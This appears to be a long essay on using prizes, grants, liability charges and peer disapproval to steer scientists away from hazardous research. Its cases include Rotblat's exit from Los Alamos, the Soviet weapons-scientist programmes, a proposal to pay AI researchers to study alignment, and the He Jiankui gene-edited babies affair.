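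Rotblat later asked other scientists why they had stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought a quick end to the war with Japan would save American lives. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He believed most of their colleagues had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use the work. Rotblat was recalling, decades later, why other people hadn't followed his example, so his account deserves some caution. If he was right, a prize might have swayed those who feared for their careers. It would have done little to sway the curious, whose main reason for staying is missing from the choice inequality.

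Leaving didn't end Rotblat's career. He took charge of nuclear physics at Liverpool, and Chadwick was glad to have him back. But the spying accusation kept him from returning to the United States until 1964, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. His later move from nuclear physics to medical physics also hurt him professionally. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, writes that Chadwick warned him the move would keep him from being elected to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. He was elected only at 86, after the physicist Rudolf Peierls took up his case.

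Rotblat won the Nobel Peace Prize in the same year, 1995. The Norwegian Nobel Committee divided it equally between him and the Pugwash Conferences, meetings at which scientists from East and West discussed disarmament. The committee's *Press release* (1995) cited their efforts against nuclear arms and did not mention his departure from Los Alamos. In the presentation speech, the committee's chairman, Francis Sejersted, praised the departure as proof of moral courage and argued that it also showed that people can choose not to build a weapon even when they know it is possible. But he said that the committee was honouring Rotblat and Pugwash for their work for disarmament and peace.

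The prize therefore mainly rewarded advocacy, and it came 51 years after Rotblat left Los Alamos. Adam Rotfeld, a peace researcher quoted in The Independent at the time, thought the committee had acted very late. By then, the most the award could do was influence other scientists. Rotblat told reporters he hoped it would "help other scientists recognize their social responsibility", according to The Moscow Times' *Anti-Bomb Activist Wins Peace Nobel*.

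### Five difficulties and possible remedies

A jury looking for examples of restraint in 1945 would probably have missed Rotblat, because he appeared to have left the bomb project and gone home because of his wife. A box of his research notes and letters had disappeared on the train to New York, and he did not explain his reasons publicly until *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). People who refuse at the outset can be even harder to find, because they have no post to resign from. In *Shadow of the Bomb*, Marnham names the physicists Max Born and Lise Meitner as two who refused any part in the bomb.

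Funders and safety committees could nominate researchers who withdraw proposals. Researchers could also deposit dated, confidential statements about projects they decided not to pursue. But together, these statements would form a list of dangerous ideas, which the foundation would have to guard.

Even if judges learn that a researcher decided against a dangerous project, they can't be sure that the researcher would otherwise have done the work. An abandoned project may reflect conscience, lack of skill or boredom. Scientists' effort is similarly hard to judge, and Gross (2024) models how this discourages ambitious projects, because failure can be mistaken for laziness.

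Judges could ask for evidence from before the decision, such as an approved grant, permission from a safety committee or promising early results. This would show that the researcher could have started the experiment, but not that it would have succeeded, so judges might have to accept that it probably would have. Motives are harder to establish. Brown calls Rotblat's departure "far more complicated" than his own moral account of it, though no less noble.

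A prize also gives people a reason to threaten dangerous work. Suppose the expected reward is worth 10, just enough to close the gap between the hazardous project and the safe one. It is also worth 10 to someone who intended to choose the safe project all along but can pretend otherwise, and that person gains by pretending if the effort and risk of doing so outweigh less than 10 of benefit. Someone might even start a hazardous project to be rewarded for stopping. To prevent this, the foundation could exclude anyone who had used a threat to bargain, consider only projects planned before it announced the prize, and make awards at irregular intervals. These rules make the prize harder to count on, but that matters little if few researchers would have held back in the hope of winning it.

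Announcing a prize may be an information hazard. AAAS asks nominators to describe an achievement in 25 to 30 words, and even a shorter description might tell a rival that a dangerous experiment is feasible. News that the transistor existed was similarly valuable to competitors. Judges could keep the details confidential and give only a general reason, or wait until the danger was widely known or a defence was available. But colleagues learn little from praise for "a responsible decision in virology", and waiting delays the reward. The easiest researcher to reward is one who gives up work whose dangers are already public, because the foundation can explain exactly what it admires.

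The remaining difficulty is that the people easiest to honour tend to have the least to lose. Rotblat was 86. Berg was an emeritus professor with a Nobel Prize when Singer supported his nomination in 2002, and she observed that he could have stayed out of public disputes and remained a comfortable, admired scientist. An early-career researcher may need a publication that a veteran could safely give up, and may not see the veteran as much of a model.

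Ctrl-Z has a separate category for graduate students and researchers within five years of their doctorate. A prize for restraint could do the same and offer a fellowship instead of a medal, so that the winner could start a safer project straight away. Young winners might also go on to support others who face the same decision. Smith felt isolated while retracting her paper and wished she could talk to someone who had done the same, and she now hopes to be that person for others.

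### Paying AI researchers to reconsider

A 2022 proposal avoided the need to prove restraint by paying researchers to think about the danger. Its supporters wanted to give a thousand leading AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the aims people intend. They would offer another $100 million for a solution that alignment specialists could not refute.

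The supporters hoped that the researchers would try to solve the problem, fail and conclude that it was very hard. In the simple model, this works through conscience. A researcher who gives harm a weight of 1 per cent would stop if three months of study raised his estimate of the harm from 100 units to 1,000. Because he is paid regardless of what he concludes, he has no need to make threats. But if he doesn't change his mind, he returns to the same job with the same incentives.

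In an online discussion of the plan, critics objected that the researchers might return convinced they had solved the problem. Even specialists disagree about what counts as a refutation. One commenter cited a scheme to make an AI system accept being switched off by keeping it uncertain about what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, thinks he and others have refuted it, but Russell, one of its authors, disagrees. Supporters suggested using respected adjudicators and stating the problem more precisely.

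Failure might not persuade anyone either. Another critic pointed out that one could equally pay a hundred alignment researchers to produce an argument for their fears that other AI researchers couldn't refute. The alignment researchers would probably fail too, but they wouldn't conclude that the danger was imaginary. This is a serious objection because the plan depends on people drawing the intended lesson from three months of failure.

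Critics also objected that employers might resent losing their staff and threaten to dismiss anyone who accepted. Paying people who already work in AI could also encourage others to join the field, much as paying slave owners to free their slaves rewards ownership. A defender replied that Britain did compensate slave owners and abolished slavery a generation before the United States. One commenter, who had avoided AI work for years for fear of hastening disaster, asked where his own million was, since the plan offered nothing to people who had already held back.

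Cost was another objection, and one critic proposed starting with one to five researchers at $500,000 each. At forty hours a week, the full plan would buy about 520,000 hours of work for $1 billion, or roughly $1,900 an hour. Rethink Priorities considered a public contest instead, with an inducement prize, which is announced in advance for reaching a stated goal. A moderately successful contest with a $100 million prize might attract 175,000 hours of work, at about $570 an hour. Those figures come from about sixteen hours' work by a self-described junior generalist and rest on a doubtful comparison with famous mathematics prizes.

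Rethink Priorities recommended that a contest have a problem with a clear test of success and judges whom outsiders would trust. It also warned that a contest might interest talented people in making AI systems more capable. Researchers paid to study alignment for three months could develop the same interest, especially if they concluded that alignment was easier than they had feared.

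## What prizes and money do to scientists' choice of work

Economists have measured how prizes and grants affect which topics scientists choose. Their studies cover ordinary research, where the aim is to attract people to a subject, whereas restraint usually means persuading them to avoid one. The main case of paying scientists to stay away from dangerous work came after the Soviet Union collapsed, when other governments paid its weapons experts to do civilian research.

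### Prizes and the growth of research topics

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, examined about 2,900 awards of 405 prizes between 1970 and 2007. They linked each award to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, for a total of 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. Because topics that attract prizes have often been growing already, they compared each prizewinning topic with five from the same discipline that had no prize but had grown in the same way over the previous ten years. They matched topics on papers, citations and the numbers of established, new and highly cited scientists.

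Ten years after the award, the prizewinning topics were producing 40 per cent more papers than the matched ones and drawing 33 per cent more citations. They had 37 per cent more newcomers, 47 per cent more of the discipline's most cited scientists, and 55 per cent more scientists who had stayed with the topic. But the topics varied a lot, and only 60 per cent of the prizewinning ones outgrew their matches, compared with the half or so expected by chance.

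Growth was greater after prizes for recent work, prizes confined to one discipline and, to a lesser extent, prizes that came with money. A cash award was associated with about 2 per cent more growth in citations, a prize confined to one discipline with about 5 per cent more, and a one-standard-deviation increase in how recent the work was with nearly 15 per cent more. Uzzi's explanation, in Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon finds study*, is that a prize for recent research makes people expect a boom. If that is right, an award that arrives half a century late, as Joseph Rotblat's did, will do little to change what scientists work on.

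These results show an association, and Jin and colleagues call their tests "non-causal". Matching makes topics alike in their past growth but not necessarily in their prospects. A jury of leading experts may recognise a breakthrough before publication counts reflect it, in which case the topic would have grown rapidly without the prize. Research funding doesn't seem to explain the growth. Jin and colleagues checked 2,853 of the topics against grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, and found that funding stayed flat after the prize.

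Even if prizes do make topics grow, they may not draw people away from other topics. Nearly half of the newcomers to prizewinning topics were publishing their first paper, so they had no earlier research topic to leave. The rest came from other topics, but Jin and colleagues did not measure whether those topics shrank. A prize for vaccine research could therefore enlarge that field without removing anyone from dangerous experiments. Even if most researchers did leave those experiments, one remaining laboratory might be enough to cause the harm.

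The study is more relevant to prizes for hazardous discoveries. In the earlier example, twenty laboratories each had a 5 per cent chance of doing a dangerous experiment. If such a prize drew in seven more laboratories with the same chance, the probability that at least one would do the experiment would rise from 64 to 75 per cent. Juries might do more good by declining to honour hazardous discoveries than by honouring the people who avoid them.

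### What Fields medallists did after winning

The mathematician John Charles Fields hoped that the Fields Medal, now the most prestigious award in mathematics, would encourage its winners to achieve more. Borjas and Doran (2013), in *Prizes and Productivity*, found that it had the opposite effect. They compared 47 medallists with 43 contenders, highly cited mathematicians who had won other major prizes but not this one. The comparison is reasonable because luck has a lot to do with who wins. The medal goes to at most four people every four years, all under about 40. Oded Schramm, for example, was born about three weeks too early to be eligible in 2002, and according to his New York Times obituary he would otherwise almost certainly have won.

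Before the medal, medallists and contenders alike published three or four papers a year. Afterwards, the medallists' output fell by about 24 per cent relative to the contenders'. If the jury could foresee who would do well, the medallists' relative output should have risen. Any such foresight therefore strengthens this finding, although it weakens the evidence on topics.

The medallists also changed subject. At first, medallists and contenders both worked outside their original and neighbouring fields about 5 per cent of the time, but this later rose to 10 per cent for the contenders and 25 per cent for the medallists. Borjas and Doran estimate that the time needed to learn unfamiliar fields explains about half of the fall in output. Stephen Smale, who won the medal for work in topology, turned to oscillators, which physicists considered elementary, and built the mathematical foundation of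 chaos theory.

The Fields Medal came with only $15,000, but its prestige brought job offers and the security to try something new. In the choice inequality, a researcher with a secure reputation may care less about V, the credit for the next discovery. This supports giving young researchers a fellowship for restraint, which could free them to change direction while they still have a career ahead of them. But the medal doesn't steer its winners towards safe subjects, and the same freedom could lead a biologist into more dangerous work. Mathematicians can also change fields without replacing a laboratory.

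### The cost of changing direction

It takes a lot of money to get biomedical scientists to change direction. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated the amount from how scientists respond to NIH calls for research on narrow topics, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. The NIH set aside roughly $2–3 million for each call. Myers measured how closely scientists' earlier work matched each call's aims and then looked at who applied. A scientist who already works on the topic gives up little by applying, while one from further away has to learn new methods and perhaps drop a promising project. Myers could therefore infer from their decisions how much expected funding it takes to make up for a given change.

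The published paper concludes that even a small change in research direction takes a substantial amount of expected funding. Myers's earlier estimates indicate the scale, though they changed as he revised the study. In the abstract of his working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he estimated that a change of one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", would take an extra $1 million a year, a four-fold increase in funds. In a later article for a London School of Economics blog, he wrote that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to make a 30 per cent change, far more than NIH awards under any of its common grants.

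The money pays for research, so it isn't a bribe. The published paper also finds that the calls attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the additional cost.

Myers used a separate comparison to measure the effect of winning a grant. NIH panels judge proposals by scientific field, but the money comes from institutes with their own budgets, such as the National Cancer Institute. Two equally good proposals can have different chances of funding because one institute has less to spend. Winners published more than losers, and their work was closer to the aims of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years.

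A grant that tempts a researcher away from a hazardous project may therefore delay the project by only a few years. But the grant may not need to be as large as Myers's figures suggest, because a virologist can give up one dangerous experiment without leaving virology. The cheapest alternative to fund is presumably a safe project that uses the same skills and equipment. Myers knew of no grant that pays scientists just to change the focus of their laboratories. Such a grant would suit someone who wants to leave a hazardous line of work but has no results yet in a new one.

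Longer grants might also help. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked a nationally representative sample of academics how hypothetical grants would affect their research strategy. Longer and larger grants both made them care less about speed, which suggests that much of the racing in science is for resources. A laboratory with five years of secure funding could more easily wait for safety approval. But longer grants also made tenured professors more willing to take risks. These are presumably risks of failure rather than accidents, but an ambitious project may involve both.

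Taking money away changes behaviour faster. *Science, Interrupted* examines laboratories whose NIH funding was held up while they waited for a renewal. In the two years around the delay, they cut monthly spending by more than 20 per cent on average and by more than 90 per cent at the lowest point. Most of the cut was in payments to employees, and laboratories with other grants were partly protected. A funder that refuses to support hazardous work, as some have done with mirror life, can therefore slow a laboratory that depends on its money, but a laboratory with several funders may carry on.

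### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to do other work

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its weapons scientists lost much of their pay and status. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent in three years. Western governments feared that impoverished experts would sell their skills to states such as Iran and North Korea, so part of the effort to dismantle the Soviet arsenal went into creating jobs for them, as the Arms Control Association explains. The main organisation for this was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded in Moscow in the early 1990s. The ISTC spent hundreds of millions of dollars on civilian projects that employed tens of thousands of scientists.

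Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the Soviet biological weapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoirs that he was so desperate for work in March 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, about 300 scientists emigrated from Biopreparat, the organisation behind much of the Soviet biological weapons programme, and nobody knew how many went to countries of concern.

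*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, which tested whether Western aid made them less willing to work in rogue states. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The figure was 12 per cent among those who had received Western grants and 25 per cent among the others, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's account of a 2004 lecture by Ball. Scientists who had worked on weapons were no more or less willing to work in these countries than the rest.

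Ball concluded that "the programs work". The difference is large, but the grants weren't assigned at random. The scientists who won them may already have had better prospects at home or closer ties to the West. The comparison group also mixed people who had applied and failed with people who had never applied. The survey measured what scientists said they would consider, not whether they went to work in North Korea. Russia's atomic energy ministry kept the survey's researchers out of its institutes, so the survey missed many of the nuclear experts who caused the most concern. The US State Department's ISTC programme funded the survey, which was evaluating the programme's work.

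Ball and Gerber reported in a conference paper, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, that Russian grants did not reduce scientists' willingness to go. The reason may be who received the grants or how much they paid. Contact with foreign colleagues may also have mattered, as well as the money. Harrington, a US official quoted in Government Executive's *Avoiding Armageddon* (1999), thought it essential to show "professional respect for their science". She called the psychological effect enormous, but said nobody could ask Congress for money to make Russian scientists feel better.

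Critics objected that the programme also helped weapons institutes survive. Scientists could work on a civilian project for part of the year and remain on the institute's staff, so foreign money helped preserve teams and laboratories that Russia could return to military use, and freed some of the institute's own budget for other purposes. This criticism is hard to dismiss. Schweitzer (2000) wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* that few Russian weapons experts had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Someone who repairs kitchens for ten years probably loses much of his weapons expertise, while an ISTC grant would have preserved at least some of it.

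The programme's defenders can reply that the handyman might have taken a better offer from abroad, and that a scientist on a civilian project has colleagues who would notice if he disappeared. Which option was safer depends on how many scientists would have left. We can't tell from the low number of known sales, which could mean either that the aid worked or that the danger was small. Keeping scientists at home was not enough in any case, because knowledge increasingly leaked through the training of foreigners inside the former Soviet Union (Parrish and Robinson, 2000). In 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on grounds of national security.

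A private programme for ordinary scientists provides better evidence on what the money could do. In 1993 the financier George Soros gave $500 each, about a year's salary, to more than 26,000 researchers in basic science across the former Soviet Union. The whole round cost just over $13 million. Applicants qualified if they had published at least three papers in approved journals since 1988. Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, could therefore compare scientists who had just reached the threshold with those who had just missed it, since the two groups were probably similar in other ways.

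The grant more than doubled the publications of scientists near the threshold and kept some of them from leaving science, especially outside Moscow, where other work and funding were scarcer. It seems to have reduced emigration only among scientists in Moscow. An extra $1,000 for the research teams of the best applicants apparently made emigration easier, probably because it kept them productive enough to attract offers from abroad. A programme meant to keep weapons experts from leaving could also make it easier for them to emigrate.

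Soros's grants of about $500 each changed scientists' careers, while Myers's estimate for a moderate change of direction was $4 million. The sums aren't strictly comparable, since Soros's grants went to individuals and Myers's figure is for laboratories, but most of the gap comes from the scientists' circumstances. The Soviet researchers had almost no other income and wanted to continue their existing work, whereas the Americans could apply for other grants and would have had to change what they worked on. Most people who do hazardous research today are closer to the Americans, so the Soviet programmes are a poor guide to what it would cost to redirect them.

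### When payment might weaken conscience

Scientists say that money matters less to them than recognition. Ballabeni, Boggio and Hemenway (2014), in *Policies to increase the social value of science and the scientist satisfaction*, surveyed 304 bioscientists at Harvard Medical School and its affiliates. Sixty per cent called prestige at least a moderately important motive, and 41 per cent said the same of money. Curiosity and benefits to health scored much higher than either. People may flatter themselves in such answers, and these respondents rated other scientists as keener on prestige than themselves.

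Even so, most of them were open to incentives. Sixty-two per cent thought financial incentives should be used to make basic research more beneficial to health, and 70 per cent favoured non-financial ones such as awards. Support for financial incentives was 75 per cent among postdoctoral researchers but only 52 per cent among the heads of laboratories, who usually decide which experiments to do. The survey covers one university and concerns benefits to health, so it shows only that many scientists don't object to incentives in principle. They might still object to being paid to give up an exciting experiment.

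A payment can backfire if people come to see a duty as a transaction, an effect that economists call crowding out. Suppose that a hazardous project is worth 50 to a researcher and a safe one is worth 40. He expects the hazardous project to cause 1,000 units of harm and gives that harm a weight of 1.2 per cent, which lowers the project's value to 38, so he chooses the safe one. A foundation then offers him 5 for his restraint, which raises the safe project's value to 45. If the offer makes him think of the decision as a business matter and his weight on harm falls to 0.4 per cent, the hazardous project is worth 46 and he chooses it instead.

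The best-known evidence comes from outside science. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) reports a survey that asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste store in their community. About half said yes, but only a quarter did when the question included compensation.

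Both results are striking, but the behaviour of late parents is weak evidence about virologists. The Swiss residents may also have reasonably inferred from the compensation that the store was more dangerous than they had thought, rather than lost their public spirit. The little evidence from science points the other way. Prizes with money were associated with slightly more growth than prizes without it, and Russian scientists with Western grants were less willing to work for hostile states, but neither study tested for crowding out. The risk of crowding out is probably greatest when the payment is small and the researcher would have held back anyway, and smallest when the money plainly covers a cost, such as the salaries of a laboratory that has to start again.

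### Charging for risk

Governments could charge researchers for doing hazardous work instead of paying them to avoid it. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016) proposed this for gain-of-function research in *Beyond Risk-Benefit Analysis*. A laboratory that might start a pandemic imposes a risk on everyone else and pays nothing for it. They would include the expected harm in the cost of the research, for example by making the laboratory liable for the damage and requiring it to insure itself.

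The premium would equal the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage, plus the insurer's costs. If an experiment had a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $100,000, and a funder might well pay that for important work. If the chance were one in ten thousand, the expected harm would be $100 million, and almost nobody would pay that. The premium is subtracted from the left side of the choice inequality. Unlike a penalty for an accident, it is due before the work begins.

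With this approach, nobody has to prove what a scientist would otherwise have done, and nobody is rewarded for threatening to do something dangerous. An insurer with its own money at stake would want to inspect the laboratory and could offer a lower premium for using a weakened strain or better containment. Funders could compare the full cost of a project with that of safer ways to answer the same question.

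Setting the premium is the hard part, because insurers normally work from records of many similar losses and have none for pandemics started by gain-of-function research. In the example, a thousand-fold difference in the estimated chance of an accident changes the premium from a minor expense to a prohibitive one, and influenza experts have disagreed by more than that. A public body could set the charge instead, but it would face the same disagreement, as well as lobbying from both sides.

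No insurer could pay for a severe pandemic. Claims would arrive from every country at once and exceed the company's assets, so it has little reason to charge for losses larger than those that would bankrupt it. A university that is liable but uninsured likewise has little reason to account for losses larger than it could pay. Governments could cover losses above a limit. The United States does something similar for nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combines compulsory insurance with a cap on liability. But if laboratories pay only for losses below the limit, the amount they pay won't reflect the risk of a catastrophe, which was the reason for charging them.

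Victims would also have to show where the outbreak began, which may be impossible if the laboratory kept poor records or destroyed them. Liability is even harder to apply to misuse, because the harm might come years later from a stranger who had read the published paper. If only one country imposed the charge, some of the work would move to other countries.

The charge could also discourage valuable research. A laboratory whose work leads to a better vaccine captures only a small part of the benefit, so if it has to pay for all the expected harm, it may drop a project that would have done more good than harm. Public grants would have to make up the difference. Governments fund much of this research, so they would pay many of the premiums themselves, though they would at least see how much the risk costs. And as with the day-care centres, a scientist who has paid the premium may feel entitled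 to take the risk.

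## Reputation and disapproval

Scientists can also discourage hazardous work by thinking less of the people who do it. Disapproval requires no budget or law, and colleagues may notice work that a funder or an insurer would miss. In the choice inequality, disapproval affects S, the severity of a sanction, and d, the chance that others notice the breach.

### How disapproval restrains

Disapproval can stop an experiment only if scientists share a norm against it. Someone must find out that a researcher is breaking the norm and tell people whose opinion the researcher values or needs. Those people must penalize the researcher, for example by ending a collaboration, rejecting a paper or refusing a post. The researcher must also expect the penalty, because an unexpected one can deter only other people.

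The chances at each step multiply. In the running example, the hazardous project is worth 10 more than the safe one. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that colleagues will agree the experiment is wrong, a 50 per cent chance that an outsider learns of it, and a 50 per cent chance that the outsider then acts. The overall chance of a sanction is 20 per cent, so a loss of 50 would offset the hazardous project's advantage. If the outsider has only a 10 per cent chance of acting, the overall chance falls to 4 per cent and the loss must be 250, which is two and a half times the credit for the discovery.

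Disapproval can fail to restrain hazardous research in several ways. If a norm comes with conditions, a researcher can claim to have met them. Laboratory work is mostly private until publication, so colleagues may not learn of it in time to object. Investors, officials or the public may admire the work even if colleagues condemn it. And colleagues may disapprove without doing anything, as many evidently did with Fritz Haber, who kept his scientific standing after the German gas attacks of the First World War.

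### What a damaged reputation costs

The best measurements of lost reputation concern retractions, the withdrawal of published papers. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) compared the earlier papers of scientists who had a paper retracted with closely matched papers by others. Citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9 per cent a year, and papers up to a decade old were affected. Citations did not fall when the scientists had reported the error themselves.

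Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, found that citations to scientists' earlier, unretracted work fell by about 10 per cent after a retraction. Citations fell more for eminent scientists than for lesser-known ones, but only when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct rather than an honest mistake.

These penalties are modest. In the races for priority that Hill and Stein studied, the losing paper received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winning one. However, that loss affected a single paper, whereas a retraction lowers citations to a scientist's other work. Citation counts also don't measure lost jobs and grants, which probably matter more after proven fraud.

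Colleagues seem to treat a retraction as evidence of how far they can trust the rest of a scientist's work, which would explain why scientists who admit a mistake are spared. But a dangerous experiment can be scientifically sound, and so give no reason to doubt the scientist's other results. Citations may therefore not fall even if colleagues are appalled, and any sanction for hazardous work would have to be a loss of posts, grants or invitations.

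The leniency towards people who report their own errors is worth copying. A laboratory that discovers it has made something more dangerous than it intended should be able to say so without ruining itself. The Ctrl-Z Award encourages the same openness about unreliable results.

### He Jiankui and the edited embryos

The best-documented test of disapproval is the case of He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen. He used CRISPR, a tool for altering DNA at chosen points, to edit human embryos, aiming to disable a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells. In October 2018 one of his volunteers gave birth to twin girls. Unlike a modified virus, a faulty edit could not have started an epidemic, but it would have harmed the children and perhaps their descendants. The case is still relevant because scientists had stated the norm in advance,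 and a surprising number of people knew that he was breaking it.

The norm dated from an international summit in Washington in December 2015. The organisers declared in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with any clinical use of heritable editing until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. Researchers could edit embryos in the laboratory but should not use them to start a pregnancy. The organising committee's chairman, the biologist David Baltimore, said it had declined to use the words "ban" or "moratorium", according to Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes*. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague".

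Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019) gives the fullest account of what followed. When the bioethicist Alta Charo asked He Jiankui whether he understood the principles in these reports, he said he had complied with all the criteria. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine, blames the scientific leadership for not setting a clear enough limit. Charo, who had helped write the 2017 report, doubts that a call for a prohibition would have stopped He Jiankui. Her doubt seems justified, because he already knew the norm. In early 2017 he told a meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible", and five weeks later he applied for ethical approval to do it.

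The breach was not well hidden either. Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist who worked for He Jiankui, listed about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected what was going on. Several objected. In January 2018 Matthew Porteus, a paediatric oncologist at Stanford, spent more than half an hour telling He Jiankui why the plan was wrong. Porteus assumed he had dissuaded him, but He Jiankui had already tried to start a pregnancy. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist and Benjamin's father, tried to slow He Jiankui down. Stephen Quake, He Jiankui's former supervisor, says he advised against the experiment and then urged him to get proper approval. But when Quake heard in April 2018 that a woman was pregnant, he replied, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"

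The Nobel laureate Craig Mello told He Jiankui that he was putting a child's health at risk for no real medical need, and asked not to be kept informed. Choi and Marchione (2019) reported in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* that Mello nevertheless remained an adviser to He Jiankui's company. Nobody in He Jiankui's circle made the gene-editing experiment public. The news broke in November 2018 because the journalist Antonio Regalado found descriptions of the experiment in a Chinese registry of clinical trials.

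If sixty people had each independently had even a 5 per cent chance of raising the alarm, there would have been a 95 per cent chance that at least one did. Their silence therefore probably had common causes. *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) reports that those who later spoke about it pointed to uncertainty over He Jiankui's intentions. Porteus and Hurlbut didn't know that the trial had begun. It was also unclear whom to tell, since He said that an ethics committee had approved the work. The hospital later denied that the committee had met and said the signatures appeared to be forged.

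Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020), in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*, propose giving worried colleagues a way to report their concerns. This would have helped someone in Porteus's position, but it would have been less likely to prompt reports from people who admired the experiment or preferred not to hear about it.

He Jiankui also seems to have expected praise. His application for ethical approval compared the project to in vitro fertilisation, whose development had won a Nobel Prize. Bill Efcavitch, an adviser to his company, thought He Jiankui was much more likely to be "demonized" than "lionized" and asked why he would risk his career. In terms of the choice inequality, He Jiankui put V very high and dS close to zero. A few people reprimanded him privately, but he did not change his mind, perhaps because none of them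 went on to impose a penalty.

### What colleagues did and what the state did

Public disapproval was immediate. More than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a declaration calling He Jiankui's research "crazy". At a second summit, in Hong Kong, Baltimore spoke of "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) called the procedure irresponsible and listed faults including a weak medical justification, a poor design and secrecy. Although the committee condemned how and when the work was done, it left the goal open, saying it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials.

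Colleagues who had encouraged He Jiankui went quiet, and he lost his university post and the leadership of a company he had founded. SUSTech is a public university, so its decision was not purely a judgement by peers. Most of the people who had known about the gene editing in advance suffered little. Stanford cleared Quake, Porteus and Hurlbut without publishing details of its review. Rice University investigated Michael Deem, He Jiankui's doctoral adviser, who has since left the university, according to Williams in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*. Deem had attended a meeting where volunteers gave consent, but his lawyers say he never met the parents of the edited children.

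The state imposed the heavier penalties. *Could anyone have stopped gene edited babies experiment* (AP, 2018) reports that the Chinese government ordered the team to stop work on 29 November 2018. A provincial inquiry then found that He Jiankui had defied government bans in pursuit of "personal fame and gain", though it published no evidence and didn't name its investigators. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he received a three-year prison sentence in 2019.

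The condemnation and prison sentence came too late for the twins and for a second woman who was already pregnant. The law professor Henry Greely, quoted in the Financial Times' *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026), thinks hundreds or even thousands of scientists could have done the experiment with enough money and "stupidity". No other team is publicly known to have produced edited babies since. Disgrace may have deterred some scientists, but so may prison, existing bans or the real chance of harming a child, and these effects are hard to separate.

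A later Chinese case followed a similar sequence, although it involved an experimental treatment rather than embryos. A child died in a gene-editing trial in Shanghai, and the researchers left the death out of their February 2026 paper. Journalists exposed it in July. In November the authorities fired the two lead researchers and barred them from government science projects for five years, according to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial*. The hospital's ethics committee had approved the study despite insufficient safety evidence.

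### The norm against embryo editing in 2026

Scientific bodies have since tried to clarify the norm and attach penalties to it. In March 2019 leading scientists asked governments to pledge voluntarily not to approve any clinical use unless certain conditions were met, according to BioSpace's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Issues Guiding Ethical Principles for Gene Editing*. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) also proposes denying academic and financial incentives to researchers who do unsanctioned work, and restricting their access to equipment and materials. The call has no legal force, according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*.

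The three bodies repeated the call that November in response to companies that wanted to go ahead. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) calls for reputational sanctions, asking regulators, funders, journal editors and scientific societies to "deny legitimacy and recognition" to anyone pursuing such work outside established ethical and legal frameworks. In August 2026, Smith and Hunt renewed the case for a moratorium in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*.

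At least two American companies are working towards embryo editing anyway: Preventive in San Francisco and Origin Genomics in New York. Origin is testing gene editors on cells from donated embryos, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, was once personally involved with He Jiankui but says he has no part in the company. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist who chaired He's session in Hong Kong, fears that Origin is moving too fast. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, doubts that such companies are honest about their aims and suspects that they want to improve babies rather than prevent disease. Tie denies any interest in improving babies.

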